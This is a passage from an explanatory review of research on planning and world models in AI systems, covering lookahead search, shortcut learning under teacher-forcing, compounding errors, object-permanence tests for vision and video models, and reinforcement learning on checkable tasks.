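When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first move, the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. This supports their claim that early commitments cause most failures. But beam search chose traps more often than the simple greedy method and still answered more questions correctly, so accuracy must also depend on something besides avoiding traps at the first move.

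FLARE is the method that Wang and colleagues propose. It puts a search procedure around the language model. The model suggests up to eight moves, and the program simulates where they lead, usually up to three steps ahead and 16 times per decision. To choose which branch to simulate next, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) ).

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that included the action, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the action there. The second part is large for actions the program has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling on the first promising branch. The language model then compares and scores whole simulated paths, and the program uses these scores to update its estimate of every action along each path. The agent then makes one move,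 and the search begins again from the new position.

FLARE raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, averaged over four language models and two agent programs. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 71.8% on the benchmark whose questions are hardest for the greedy method, and from 78.2% to 89.9% and 76.5% to 87.8% on the other two. On the hardest benchmark, in one of the agent programs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.9% with FLARE, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 68.6% without it. In the other program, the two were level.

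These gains are large, but they don't show that the models couldn't judge the consequences of a move. The same language model proposed the moves and scored the simulated paths, and it could evaluate a path reasonably well once the program had simulated it. The greedy procedure didn't include this evaluation step.

### Does a language model ignore the future?

Wang and colleagues treat ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as a step-wise greedy policy because, they argue, the model picks each step for its local plausibility. Their whole argument depends on this comparison. Greedy choice does no harm if the score reflects everything an action will lead to, because the highest-scoring action is then the best one. The traveller's score in the island example fails because it measures only distance. But a language model reads a description of the problem, and if the description mentions the ferry,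 "take the bus to the harbour" may well become its most probable continuation.

Researchers can investigate how much a model's probabilities reflect text it has yet to write. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that Anthropic's Claude plans backwards when writing rhymes, so that a word due at the end of a line influences the words before it. The paper found that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, completes the rhyming task by improvising. Both models produce one token at a time, so producing text this way doesn't by itself rule out planning.

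A model that predicts one token at a time can also use a chain of thought to compare possible futures before it acts. Before choosing a bus, for example, it can write that the village has no boats, that the harbour has a ferry, and that it should therefore go to the harbour. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that working through intermediate results in this way should count as a form of reasoning even if it differs from how people reason. None of the four models in the main FLARE experiments was a reasoning model.

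One of Wang and colleagues' own comparisons suggests that such training makes a difference. They also tested FLARE in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and use objects through text commands. A standard agent completed 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without FLARE's search, a difference of less than one task in the 200 sampled. On this test, the trained agent did about as well without the explicit planning mechanisms that Wang and colleagues conclude are necessary for coherent behaviour.

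LeCun argues, according to 鉅亨網, that a chain of thought compares which passage sounds more like a good plan, and that this differs from predicting how an action would change the world. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of noughts and crosses, provides some support. In one game, a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote out what its opponent would have to do after its move and then chose an optimal move, but it described the current board wrongly. In another game, the board had one O and six empty squares. The model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, and again it played an optimal move.

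Lookahead that starts from the wrong board cannot correctly simulate the game, so something else probably led to these moves. They are only two examples from a very small game, where a model could learn good moves from surface patterns. Still, they show that text resembling lookahead is weak evidence of lookahead. The length of the text is also unreliable evidence. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained small networks on records of a search algorithm and found only a loose relation between a problem's difficulty and how much the networks wrote about it. Performance on unfamiliar problems is better evidence, because a model that has only learned to imitate the wording of plans should do badly on them.

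### Learning a shortcut instead of a plan

Predicting the next word could also harm planning earlier, during training. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could in principle reproduce any text, including perfect plans, because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities. They ask whether ordinary training would find such a predictor.

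In ordinary training, called teacher-forcing, the model predicts each token of a correct answer while it can see all the correct tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a simple puzzle on which teacher-forcing fails, using a star-shaped graph with several arms leading out from a central point. The model receives the central point, the end of one arm and a shuffled list of the graph's links, and has to write the path from the centre to that end.

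Suppose the centre is 7, one arm runs 7 → 12 → 40 → 3, and the other runs 7 → 25 → 8 → 61. The goal is 61, so the answer is 7, 25, 8, 61. The only choice is between 12 and 25, and it is easy for a solver that works backwards. The point before 61 is 8, the point before 8 is 25, and 25 comes directly after the centre.

But when the model is trained to predict 8, its input already includes 25 from the correct answer. It only has to find the link that starts at 25 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues. The shortcut works for every point except the first one after the centre. Once the model has learned it, predicting the later points no longer helps it learn to find the path, so it has to learn that from the single token for the first point.

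A single token gives the model very little to learn from. The model has to discover several operations that work only in combination, and if any of them is wrong, the prediction is usually no better than a guess. If there were ten candidates for each of five operations, only one combination in 100,000 would work, and a combination with four correct operations would usually predict no better than one with none.

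The experimental results matched this analysis. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs until they answered every training example correctly, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with d arms, the models chose the right path about one time in d, the same as random guessing. This happened with a small transformer trained from scratch, with GPT-2 Large, and with Mamba, a network of a different design. The models had learned the shortcut, because when the researchers supplied a random first point, they followed that arm to its end almost every time, even if it was the wrong arm.

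Two changes to the training helped. When the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, even those trained from scratch learned the task, because no step required a choice between arms. The other change hid the earlier part of the answer, so the models had nothing to copy. Most models then failed to learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they also solved new puzzles, and they learned the points near the goal first.

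This result is stronger than a low score on a difficult test, because the puzzle is easy and the test graphs were of the same kind as the training graphs. However, it concerns only one way of training. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that language models of the usual design can represent a solution, but leaves open whether teacher-forcing can teach them one. Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjecture that a model trained on novels would introduce conflicts at random and invent contrived resolutions for them, though they say this is hard to test.

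They also note that their finding is compatible with research in which a chain of thought makes difficult tasks learnable. The model in their experiment had to give the first point immediately. If it could first write that 61 follows 8 and 8 follows 25, that hard choice would become another lookup. Reinforcement learning may also help, because a model that learns from its own attempts isn't shown the correct answer in advance and so has nothing to copy from. Reasoning models have both advantages, but their training still starts with a long stage of ordinary next-word prediction.

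### How errors compound

In the star graph a model goes wrong at the first step and then continues faithfully along the wrong arm. LeCun's best-known objection concerns models that are nearly always right. In a 2023 debate he showed a slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that a model feeds its own output back in as input. If each step is correct with probability p, errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Turning the formula round gives the longest task that succeeds with probability s:

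n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Chance that each step is correct | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The first row looks hopeless for long tasks, but the other rows are more encouraging. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete is still growing quickly.

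They also tested whether errors behave as the formula assumes. To separate carrying out a plan from finding one, they gave the models the plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. It then received one word per turn and had to keep a running total of the words' values. If "apple" is 17 and "grape" is −42, the correct total is 17 after the first word and −25 after the second.

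Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without thinking first, even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of having made no mistakes fall below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the chance of success shrank faster than pⁿ, which assumes constant accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues traced part of the fall to the models' own mistakes. They inserted invented answers into the record of earlier turns, varied how many were wrong, and found that models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free record, but they too got worse when it contained errors. A system trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a pattern of mistakes. This is worse for an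 agent than LeCun's formula suggests, because one error makes the next more likely.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to think before answering. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had directed these models towards completing the task, or that they worked out each turn without using their old answers. Removing the earlier turns from the record also helped models that didn't think first.

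Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. When they had to answer directly, even very large models failed to add up more than about six words. With thinking, and a required accuracy of 80%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120 words, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. These 2025 models already had lower error rates than those that make the formula look like a decisive objection.

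The experiment, however, tests how well models carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. A model that adds up 2,000 numbers does not have to choose between options such as a village and a harbour. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where there are many possible actions and several plans may be correct. The result is most useful for interpreting failures such as the collapse on long puzzles, where a model may have had the plan but lost track of the current step.

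The formula also holds only if the agent never corrects an error. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors. Then only one step in 1,000 leaves lasting damage, and the agent's chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. An agent can move a misplaced block, but it can't recover a file after deleting the only copy.

An agent must recognise an error before it can repair it, and Kambhampati and colleagues doubted in 2024 that it could. They had asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. Later evidence on reasoning models is mixed. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026)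 examined four of them and found that over 90% of their revisions left a correct answer correct or a wrong one wrong. Rechecking a correct answer should leave it correct, but the revisions also seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one. Agents have an advantage over models that answer in a single piece of text, because the environment often exposes the error. If a door stays locked or a program crashes, the agent doesn't have to find the mistake by rereading its plan.

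Kambhampati and colleagues saw no reason to expect useful self-criticism from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems provides something similar, because it rewards attempts in which the model notices a mistake and recovers. When OpenAI released o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan*, a paper by the developers of the planning benchmark PlanBench, described its performance as "a quantum improvement" but far from perfect. A more recent podcast with Kambhampati, Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*, describes reasoning models as having moved the checker into training, where a program that once had to reject a model's bad plans during use now scores the model's attempts. The podcast also discusses whether the result is reasoning or a larger stock of remembered cases, which is a narrower question than whether language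 models can plan at all.

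## The case that models lack experience of objects

Another explanation for the weakness is that language models learn from text, and writers leave out what every reader already knows. The facts that infants learn first may therefore be among the rarest in print. For example, a recipe writer may tell the cook to put dough in the fridge and take it out an hour later, but won't add that the dough still exists while the door is shut.

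Text also describes actions without their sensory results. The sentence "she pushed the door open" doesn't convey how hard she pushed, how far the door swung or what came into view behind it. A model trained on records also can't choose what happens in them. A child who drops a spoon from a high chair can drop it again, or drop a feather instead, and compare the results. The model has only descriptions of the drops that other people chose to make and thought worth describing. It could therefore write fluently about hidden objects and still lose track of one in a video or a simulated room.

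If models handle objects poorly because they lack experience of them, training on video or on the results of actions should help a great deal. Larger models and longer reasoning should help little, because neither adds that experience.

### Moravec's paradox and core knowledge

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has worked on vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people find them effortless. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it difficult even when the problem is simple. So how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to program. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal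 Language Models*, see the same paradox in vision-language models that solve geometry problems but have trouble counting objects.

Elizabeth Spelke, one of the psychologists behind the drawbridge experiment with infants, developed core-knowledge theory, which holds that the human mind contains several separate systems for representing objects, actions, numbers, space and social relations. A one-year-old has these systems, but a computer does not. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as working from early in life and supporting later learning about the physical world. They include object permanence and the principle that one solid object cannot pass through another.

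These ideas support the lack-of-experience explanation less than they seem to. Moravec and Spelke both attribute much of what infants can do to evolution, and a five-month-old has had very little experience. If infants learn quickly because they start with the right structure, a model that fails may lack that structure, and more video may not supply it. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) points out that "innate" can refer to the content of learning or to its machinery. A child might be born with the idea of an object, or only with a way of learning that soon produces it.

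### The CoreCognition test

Li and colleagues built a test called CoreCognition to find out whether vision-language models have this early knowledge. Its 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos cover 12 abilities, arranged by the stage at which children acquire them in Piaget's theory. Nine are "low-level", including object permanence, continuity, intuitive physics and seeing a scene from another person's viewpoint. The three "high-level" abilities are recognising intentions, mechanical reasoning and tool use. The researchers tested 230 models with 11 different prompts each.

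| | Permanence | Another's viewpoint | Recognising intentions | Tool use | Average of all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 92% | 82% | 92% | 87% |
| OpenAI o1 | 57% | 55% | 88% | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 43% | 85% | 97% | 69% |
| InternVL3-78B | 74% | 74% | 35% | 92% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32% | 35% | 74% | 95% | 61% |

Most models did better on the high-level abilities than on the low-level ones, although children acquire the low-level ones first. Some open models were exceptions. InternVL3-78B was much better than GPT-4o at object permanence and much worse at recognising intentions, and several others had a similar profile.

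Li and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of models of different sizes, and it rose significantly less steeply for seven of the nine low-level abilities than for the high-level ones. Larger models did worse at taking another's viewpoint. Training models to reason before answering made no clear difference on ten of the 12 abilities. The lack-of-experience explanation predicts both the uneven effect of size and the lack of a clear effect from reasoning training on most abilities.

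The tool-use scores are harder to reconcile with the claim that models lack experience of objects. The models chose the right tool in a picture more often than people did, although the models in the Animal-AI experiment rarely managed to use one. Choosing a tool from a list may require only knowledge that is common in text. The effect of prompts also fits the claim poorly. Accuracy rose by more than 6% when the prompt briefly described the concept behind a question, so the models had some knowledge that they didn't use without a reminder.

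The permanence questions also measure object tracking, because a typical one is a shell game with a ball hidden under shuffled cups.

### Separating understanding from shortcuts

Li and colleagues used a method they call concept hacking to detect shortcuts like the one models took in the popcorn story. They made a second version of each of 45 questions, keeping the wording the same but changing the feature that decides the answer.

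Suppose a photograph shows a long bridge that seems to narrow as it recedes, and a model is asked whether the far end is really narrower. The answer is no, because distance makes things look smaller. In the altered picture, the bridge really does narrow, so the answer is yes. A model that understands perspective should get both right, while one that has learned to answer "no" whenever it sees a receding bridge will get only the ordinary picture right. Li and colleagues count a wrong answer on the ordinary picture as a lack of core knowledge, even if the answer on the altered one is right, because a model that takes appearances literally would get the altered one right by accident.

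The study found many models of each kind. GPT-4o, for example, did well on the ordinary versions but worse than chance on the altered ones. Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on the two. The method is good, but with only 45 pairs, each question changes a score by about two percentage points. The altered pictures are also deliberately unusual, so some of the errors may come from misreading them.

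GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old models. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) included slightly newer ones in a test that separates perceiving a scene from predicting what happens next. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90–97% on judging where objects are relative to each other, whereas the best earlier models had scored 71–73%. The newest models scored 60–79% on predicting how objects would slide or collide, up from 47–60%. They stayed at or below 70% on locating objects from several views, where people exceeded 90%. Some of these weaknesses shrank within about a year, although the newest models answered only 100 questions per task.

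In a more recent paper, *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026), Luo, Li and colleagues, who include several of the CoreCognition researchers, tested 112 models on conservation, the principle that pouring water into a taller glass, for instance, doesn't change how much there is. Each scene had a counterpart in which the quantity did change. The models were close to chance overall, and those that did better when the quantity stayed the same did worse when it changed. Control experiments showed that the models tended to favour the answer "it stays the same" because of the text alone.

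This qualifies the idea that text leaves out what infants know. Text had apparently taught the models the conservation rule, which textbooks discuss at length, but the models had difficulty telling from the images whether the rule applied. Luo and colleagues found that neither more video frames nor different prompts helped.

### Learning from video instead of text

LeCun proposes training a network on video instead of text, by hiding parts of the video and having the network predict an abstract representation of them. Other methods predict the pixels of the hidden parts. He calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

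In the video version, V-JEPA, software cuts a clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for two frames, and hides about 90% of them. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, and a predictor network estimates the numbers for the hidden blocks. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, which receives the whole clip, supplies the correct numbers. Training then reduces

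loss = average over hidden blocks i of ‖P(E(visible blocks))ᵢ − Ē(whole clip)ᵢ‖₁,

where E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the copy, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences.

Suppose a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day. Nobody can predict how every leaf will move, and a network trained to predict every pixel will use much of its capacity on the leaves. A network that predicts a representation of the scene can leave out the leaves and keep the ball. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

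Meta's V-JEPA 2, the best-known model of this type, learned from over a million hours of internet video. Its developers then used 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that predicts the results of a robot's actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this version could plan how to grasp and move objects in unfamiliar surroundings when given intermediate goals. Learning from video helped the robot act on objects it could see.

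Researchers test what such models have learned about physics with a method based on the infant looking-time experiments. They show the model two matching clips, one possible and one impossible, and count a success if its prediction error is higher for the impossible clip. One size of V-JEPA 2 succeeds on about 84% of pairs in IntPhys, a 2019 set of such clips. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA 2 scored 52% on IntPhys 2, which has more realistic lighting and moving cameras. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 96%.

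Even a success can be misleading, because the usual score averages the error over the whole picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible, then measured the error there for a V-JEPA model partway through training on video from children's head cameras. On 150 pairs of clips, the usual score and the local score disagreed 43 times. In 19 of those cases only the usual score was right, so the larger error had come from a part of the scene where nothing impossible happened.

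### What V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden ball

A more direct method is to look at what the predictor fills in where the hidden object should be. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, did this in October 2026 with computer-drawn scenes in which a ball moves along a row. At a chosen moment they hid the strip of the picture that contained the ball's path, and the predictor had to fill in the strip from the rest of the clip. The researchers also gave the encoder two complete versions of the clip, one in which the ball carried on and one in which it vanished. They then checked which version the predictor's output resembled more. In symbols, they calculated

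e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁,

where ẑ is the prediction for the strip and the two z's are the encoder's representations of the strip with and without the ball. A positive e means that the prediction is closer to the version with the ball.

They repeated this for 60 scenes with balls of different sizes. The predictor works in steps of two frames, or 0.27 seconds. The middle-sized V-JEPA 2 model placed the ball in the strip in 92% of scenes in the first step after it disappeared, and in none in the next step. The smaller and larger models also lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

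A low figure could mean that the method favours an empty strip, so the researchers ran controls. When they drew no ball, the middle-sized model's output matched the version with a ball in 30% of scenes in the first step and in none in the second. Copying the last visible picture of the strip kept a stationary ball in 97–98% of scenes, which shows that the measure can detect a ball that is there. V-JEPA 2 kept a stationary ball in only 13–41% of scenes, depending on the model's size.

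Xie and Alanwar then looked for the missing information in the encoder. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output correctly identified whether a visible ball was present every time. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a classifier could still identify the box's contents from the encoder's output with 91–100% accuracy for the remaining 3.5 seconds. But half a second after the box closed, the same kind of classifier found a ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes, even though the information was available to the predictor.

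This doesn't quite mean that the encoder remembers the ball, because it processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed. An agent has to retain the information after those frames are gone. When a real hand closed over a coin, the encoder lost most of the information too.

The middle-sized model did not lose the ball completely. On the scale of e, its output moved only from +0.014 to −0.030 between the first two steps, and it stayed well above the −0.094 of the control without a ball. A trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to keep e positive. The result also depended on how much of the picture was visible. V-JEPA 2 learned with about 90% of each clip hidden. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much in the test, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. Hiding more may have helped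 the middle-sized model because a predictor surrounded by visible background fills the strip with more background, whereas one with few visible blocks nearby has to rely on earlier frames.

The comparison with two other models doesn't support LeCun's argument for predicting representations. VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, retained almost no information about the hidden ball. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1, which predicts video one token at a time, as a language model predicts text, retained information about a stationary ball in a box for over two seconds but lost it when the ball was carried in a moving box. Because the three models have to be measured differently, this comparison can't rank them, but it doesn't suggest that token-by-token prediction is the main obstacle.

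### Training a model to keep hidden objects

Xie and Alanwar then asked how much training it would take to change the result. They trained only the predictor, not the encoder, for 3,000 steps on computer-drawn scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The predictor had to fill in the inside of the open box. Before this training, it put the ball there in at most 17% of scenes. Afterwards, it did so in all of them, even when the box had been shut for almost three seconds. In two control conditions, where the box never held a ball or the ball left the scene as the box closed, it put a ball in the box in at most 2% of scenes.

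The test scenes came from the same drawing program as the training scenes, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The model still scored 85–97% against backgrounds from natural video, though. The training also seems to have produced a fixed assumption. In another test, the last few frames showed that the strip was empty, which would make a person at least reconsider, but the retrained predictor still put the ball there for most of the time before those frames.

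The retraining raised the model's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the model improved because it had learned permanence, Xie and Alanwar trained other copies of the predictor without the container lessons. One copy was trained on scenes in which objects moved normally, another on scenes in which nothing moved, and a third on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame.

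| Training of the predictor | IntPhys score | Scenes in which it kept a moving ball for about one second |
|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 84.2% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 58% |

The copy trained on motionless scenes scored almost as well on IntPhys as the copy trained on moving ones, yet it usually lost the moving ball. The copy trained on jumping objects kept the ball far more often but had a lower IntPhys score, perhaps because it had learned to expect jumps, so its error did not rise when an object in a test clip jumped. None of the three reliably kept a ball in a closed box. The copies' ranking on IntPhys also changed when the researchers calculated the score differently. A better score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model represents hidden objects.

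Zhang and colleagues trained a video-generating model on object permanence at a much larger scale. They designed 150 types of scene, including balls that roll through tunnels and cups that change places, and produced 10,000 clips of each. They then trained the model, a 16-billion-parameter one from Nvidia, to continue each clip from its halfway point. They compared it with 13 other video models by showing pairs of results to 20 people, who chose the better one without knowing which model had made it.

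The trained model came third overall and first among the four that truly continue a clip. Its lead over the next of those four on a chess-style rating scale corresponds to winning about 78% of direct comparisons. In one scene, a ball lies under the front cup on a turntable that then makes half a turn. The trained model showed the back cup lifting to reveal the ball. Seedance 2.5, a commercial model, turned the table correctly but showed the ball under the cup now at the front.

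The ranking doesn't show how much the training contributed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in other ways, and the exam used the same 150 types of scene as the training. The two commercial models at the top had no training on these clips. The trained model also ranked only eighth on collisions, so what it learned about hidden objects did not carry over to every aspect of how solid objects behave.

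### Learning from a child's view

In one comparison on IntPhys 2, neither a child's viewpoint nor a much larger quantity of video made much difference. Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. Young children see a few rooms from low down, with objects constantly moving in and out of view, and a model may need this kind of experience more than it needs millions of hours of video. But the model scored 50%, and a V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than 3,000 times as much video scored 52%. Child-scale training can also leave a model poorly prepared for other places. *BabyVLM-V2* reports that a model trained on the same recordings did very badly on a different collection of first-person video, which contained many unfamiliar objects.

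Su and colleagues suggest that models may lack experience of acting, which children get by moving and seeing what changes as a result. Aw and colleagues instead changed what the model has to predict. Their model, BabyZWM, receives one complete frame of a video and about 10% of a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The complete frame shows what things look like, so the visible pieces of the second mainly add information about what has moved.

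After training, the researchers can shift one small piece of an object in the second frame and see what else the model moves with it. Parts that move together probably belong to the same object. This test resembles poking a toy to find where it ends, except that the model never touches anything.

After training on 868 hours of video from children's head cameras, BabyZWM scored close to 100% on almost every part of a test of simple physical interactions, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves the one beneath it. V-JEPA 2 did as well when trained on internet video, but not when trained on the same head-camera recordings. BabyZWM was almost as good when trained on 132 hours from a single child. It was much worse at judging motion when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames. A suitable training objective can therefore greatly reduce the amount of video a model needs, at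 least for learning how visible objects move.

These results don't show that BabyZWM has object permanence. Aw and colleagues didn't test for it because the model considers only two frames at a time. *Objects Before Words* (2026) proposes building objects in from the start. Its program learns words from a child's recordings, and it also divides the picture into regions and follows them across nearby frames. This design is closer to Spelke's theory than BabyZWM is, because BabyZWM starts with machinery for learning and has to discover objects.

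The case that models lack experience of objects is therefore only partly right. A model that has to recognise a hidden object in a video needs to learn from images, but the experiments don't show that an agent working entirely in text does. The conservation results suggest that models can learn at least some of the rules from text. Video alone isn't enough, since V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of it and still retained little information about a hidden ball. The prediction task seems to matter more than the amount of video. The evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the data, because the container training changed both the scenes and the parts the predictor had to fill in.

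Researchers don't yet know whether a learner has to act for itself. BabyZWM learned a good deal without acting, but nobody has shown that it can keep track of a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar didn't apply their test to the version of V-JEPA 2 trained on robot actions. If that version kept track of the ball where the released model lost track of it, the argument for learning through action would be much stronger.

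## The case that training and computation are closing the gap

A more optimistic explanation is that the language models of 2023 planned badly because nobody had trained them to plan. Their training taught them to continue text, and then to give answers that human raters liked, but neither stage required them to produce a sequence of actions that worked.

If this is right, the weakness should shrink when developers train models on tasks that only a working sequence of actions can solve, and when they let models compute for longer before answering. Since late 2024, developers have done both on a large scale, and scores on planning tests have risen steeply.

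### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A task is checkable if a program can tell whether an attempt at it succeeded. A plan checker can do this for Blocksworld, a set of tests can do it for computer code, and a stored answer can do it for a mathematics problem. Training on such tasks repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at one task. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
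2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the network so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become slightly more probable, and the tokens in worse-than-average attempts slightly less probable.

In a widely used version called GRPO, the weight of attempt i in the last step is

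Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Suppose that two out of eight attempts at a puzzle succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

In this simple form, every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit. If the model made a bad move, noticed it and took it back, training reinforces the bad move as well as the correction. This is crude, but checking is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over thousands of tasks the model learns to check more often, without anyone having to write example solutions that include checking.

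The older method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared the two methods on versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, using separate tests for five skills. Two of these skills, simulation (tracing a process step by step) and enumeration (listing every option that meets some conditions), matter a good deal for planning. The version trained by reinforcement learning performed fairly evenly across the five skills, while the version trained by imitation often improved sharply at one skill and fell below the original model at others, such as simulation and enumeration.

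However, reinforcement learning teaches the model nothing when all eight attempts fail, because every reward equals the average and all the weights are zero. A model that solves a puzzle once in 1,000 attempts would get at least one success in a group of eight less than 1% of the time. Developers can start with easier versions of the task and make them harder as the model improves, but the model still needs some successes at the start.

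### Chain of thought as search

A chain of thought lets a model try a move and take it back, which it can't do if it must answer immediately. Here is a short trace a model might write for the three-block puzzle in which C starts on A, B stands alone, and the goal is A on B and B on C.

| Line | Text in the chain of thought | What the line does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C is on A. B is on the table. I need A on B and B on C. | Records the start and the goal |
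| 2 | Try B onto C. Now B is on C, and C is on A. | Tries a move and records the result |
| 3 | A is at the bottom, and freeing it means taking B off again. Back to line 1. | Finds a problem and backs up |
| 4 | Try C onto the table. Now all three are on the table. | Tries an alternative |
| 5 | Try A onto B. Now B can't go onto C, because A is on it. Back to line 4. | Finds a problem and backs up |
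| 6 | Try B onto C, then A onto B. Now A is on B, and B is on C. | Reaches the goal |
| 7 | Both parts of the goal hold. | Checks the result |

No block has moved yet, so the model can submit the six actions that work and leave out the two false starts. When it writes line 6, it can read the arrangement in line 4 instead of reconstructing it.

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) name these steps in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. The trace uses backtracking (revisiting and correcting earlier reasoning), verification (checking steps against set criteria) and forward chaining (working from known facts towards the goal). It doesn't use backward chaining, which works from the goal to its prerequisites. A solver who began with "A ends up on top, so it must go on last" would not have written lines 2, 3 and 5. Kargupta and colleagues examined about 192,000 traces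 from 18 models and found that the models relied more on forward chaining than people did.

Written search also has to be selective, because no chain of thought could list every arrangement of even ten blocks. The model has to choose promising moves to try first and abandon bad ones early. Reinforcement learning can improve both, because attempts that search for too long run out of tokens and receive no reward.

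### Planning before the words appear

Some planning may also happen inside the network before any of it appears in the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that activity representing "rabbit" and "habit", two words that could end the second line, appeared before the model had written any of that line.

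When they then suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although this ruined the rhyme. These interventions matter more than the first observation because a network could contain a trace of a likely later word without using it. Here, changing the trace changed the words leading up to the end of the line.

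Later work suggests that this ability varies between models, and even between similar tasks given to the same model. The 2025 study that found Google's small Gemma-2-2B improvising its rhymes also tested it on short programming tasks, where it selected a later token in advance only some of the time. The researchers also compared the original Gemma with a version trained to follow instructions, and found that the extra training had refined planning already present in the original.

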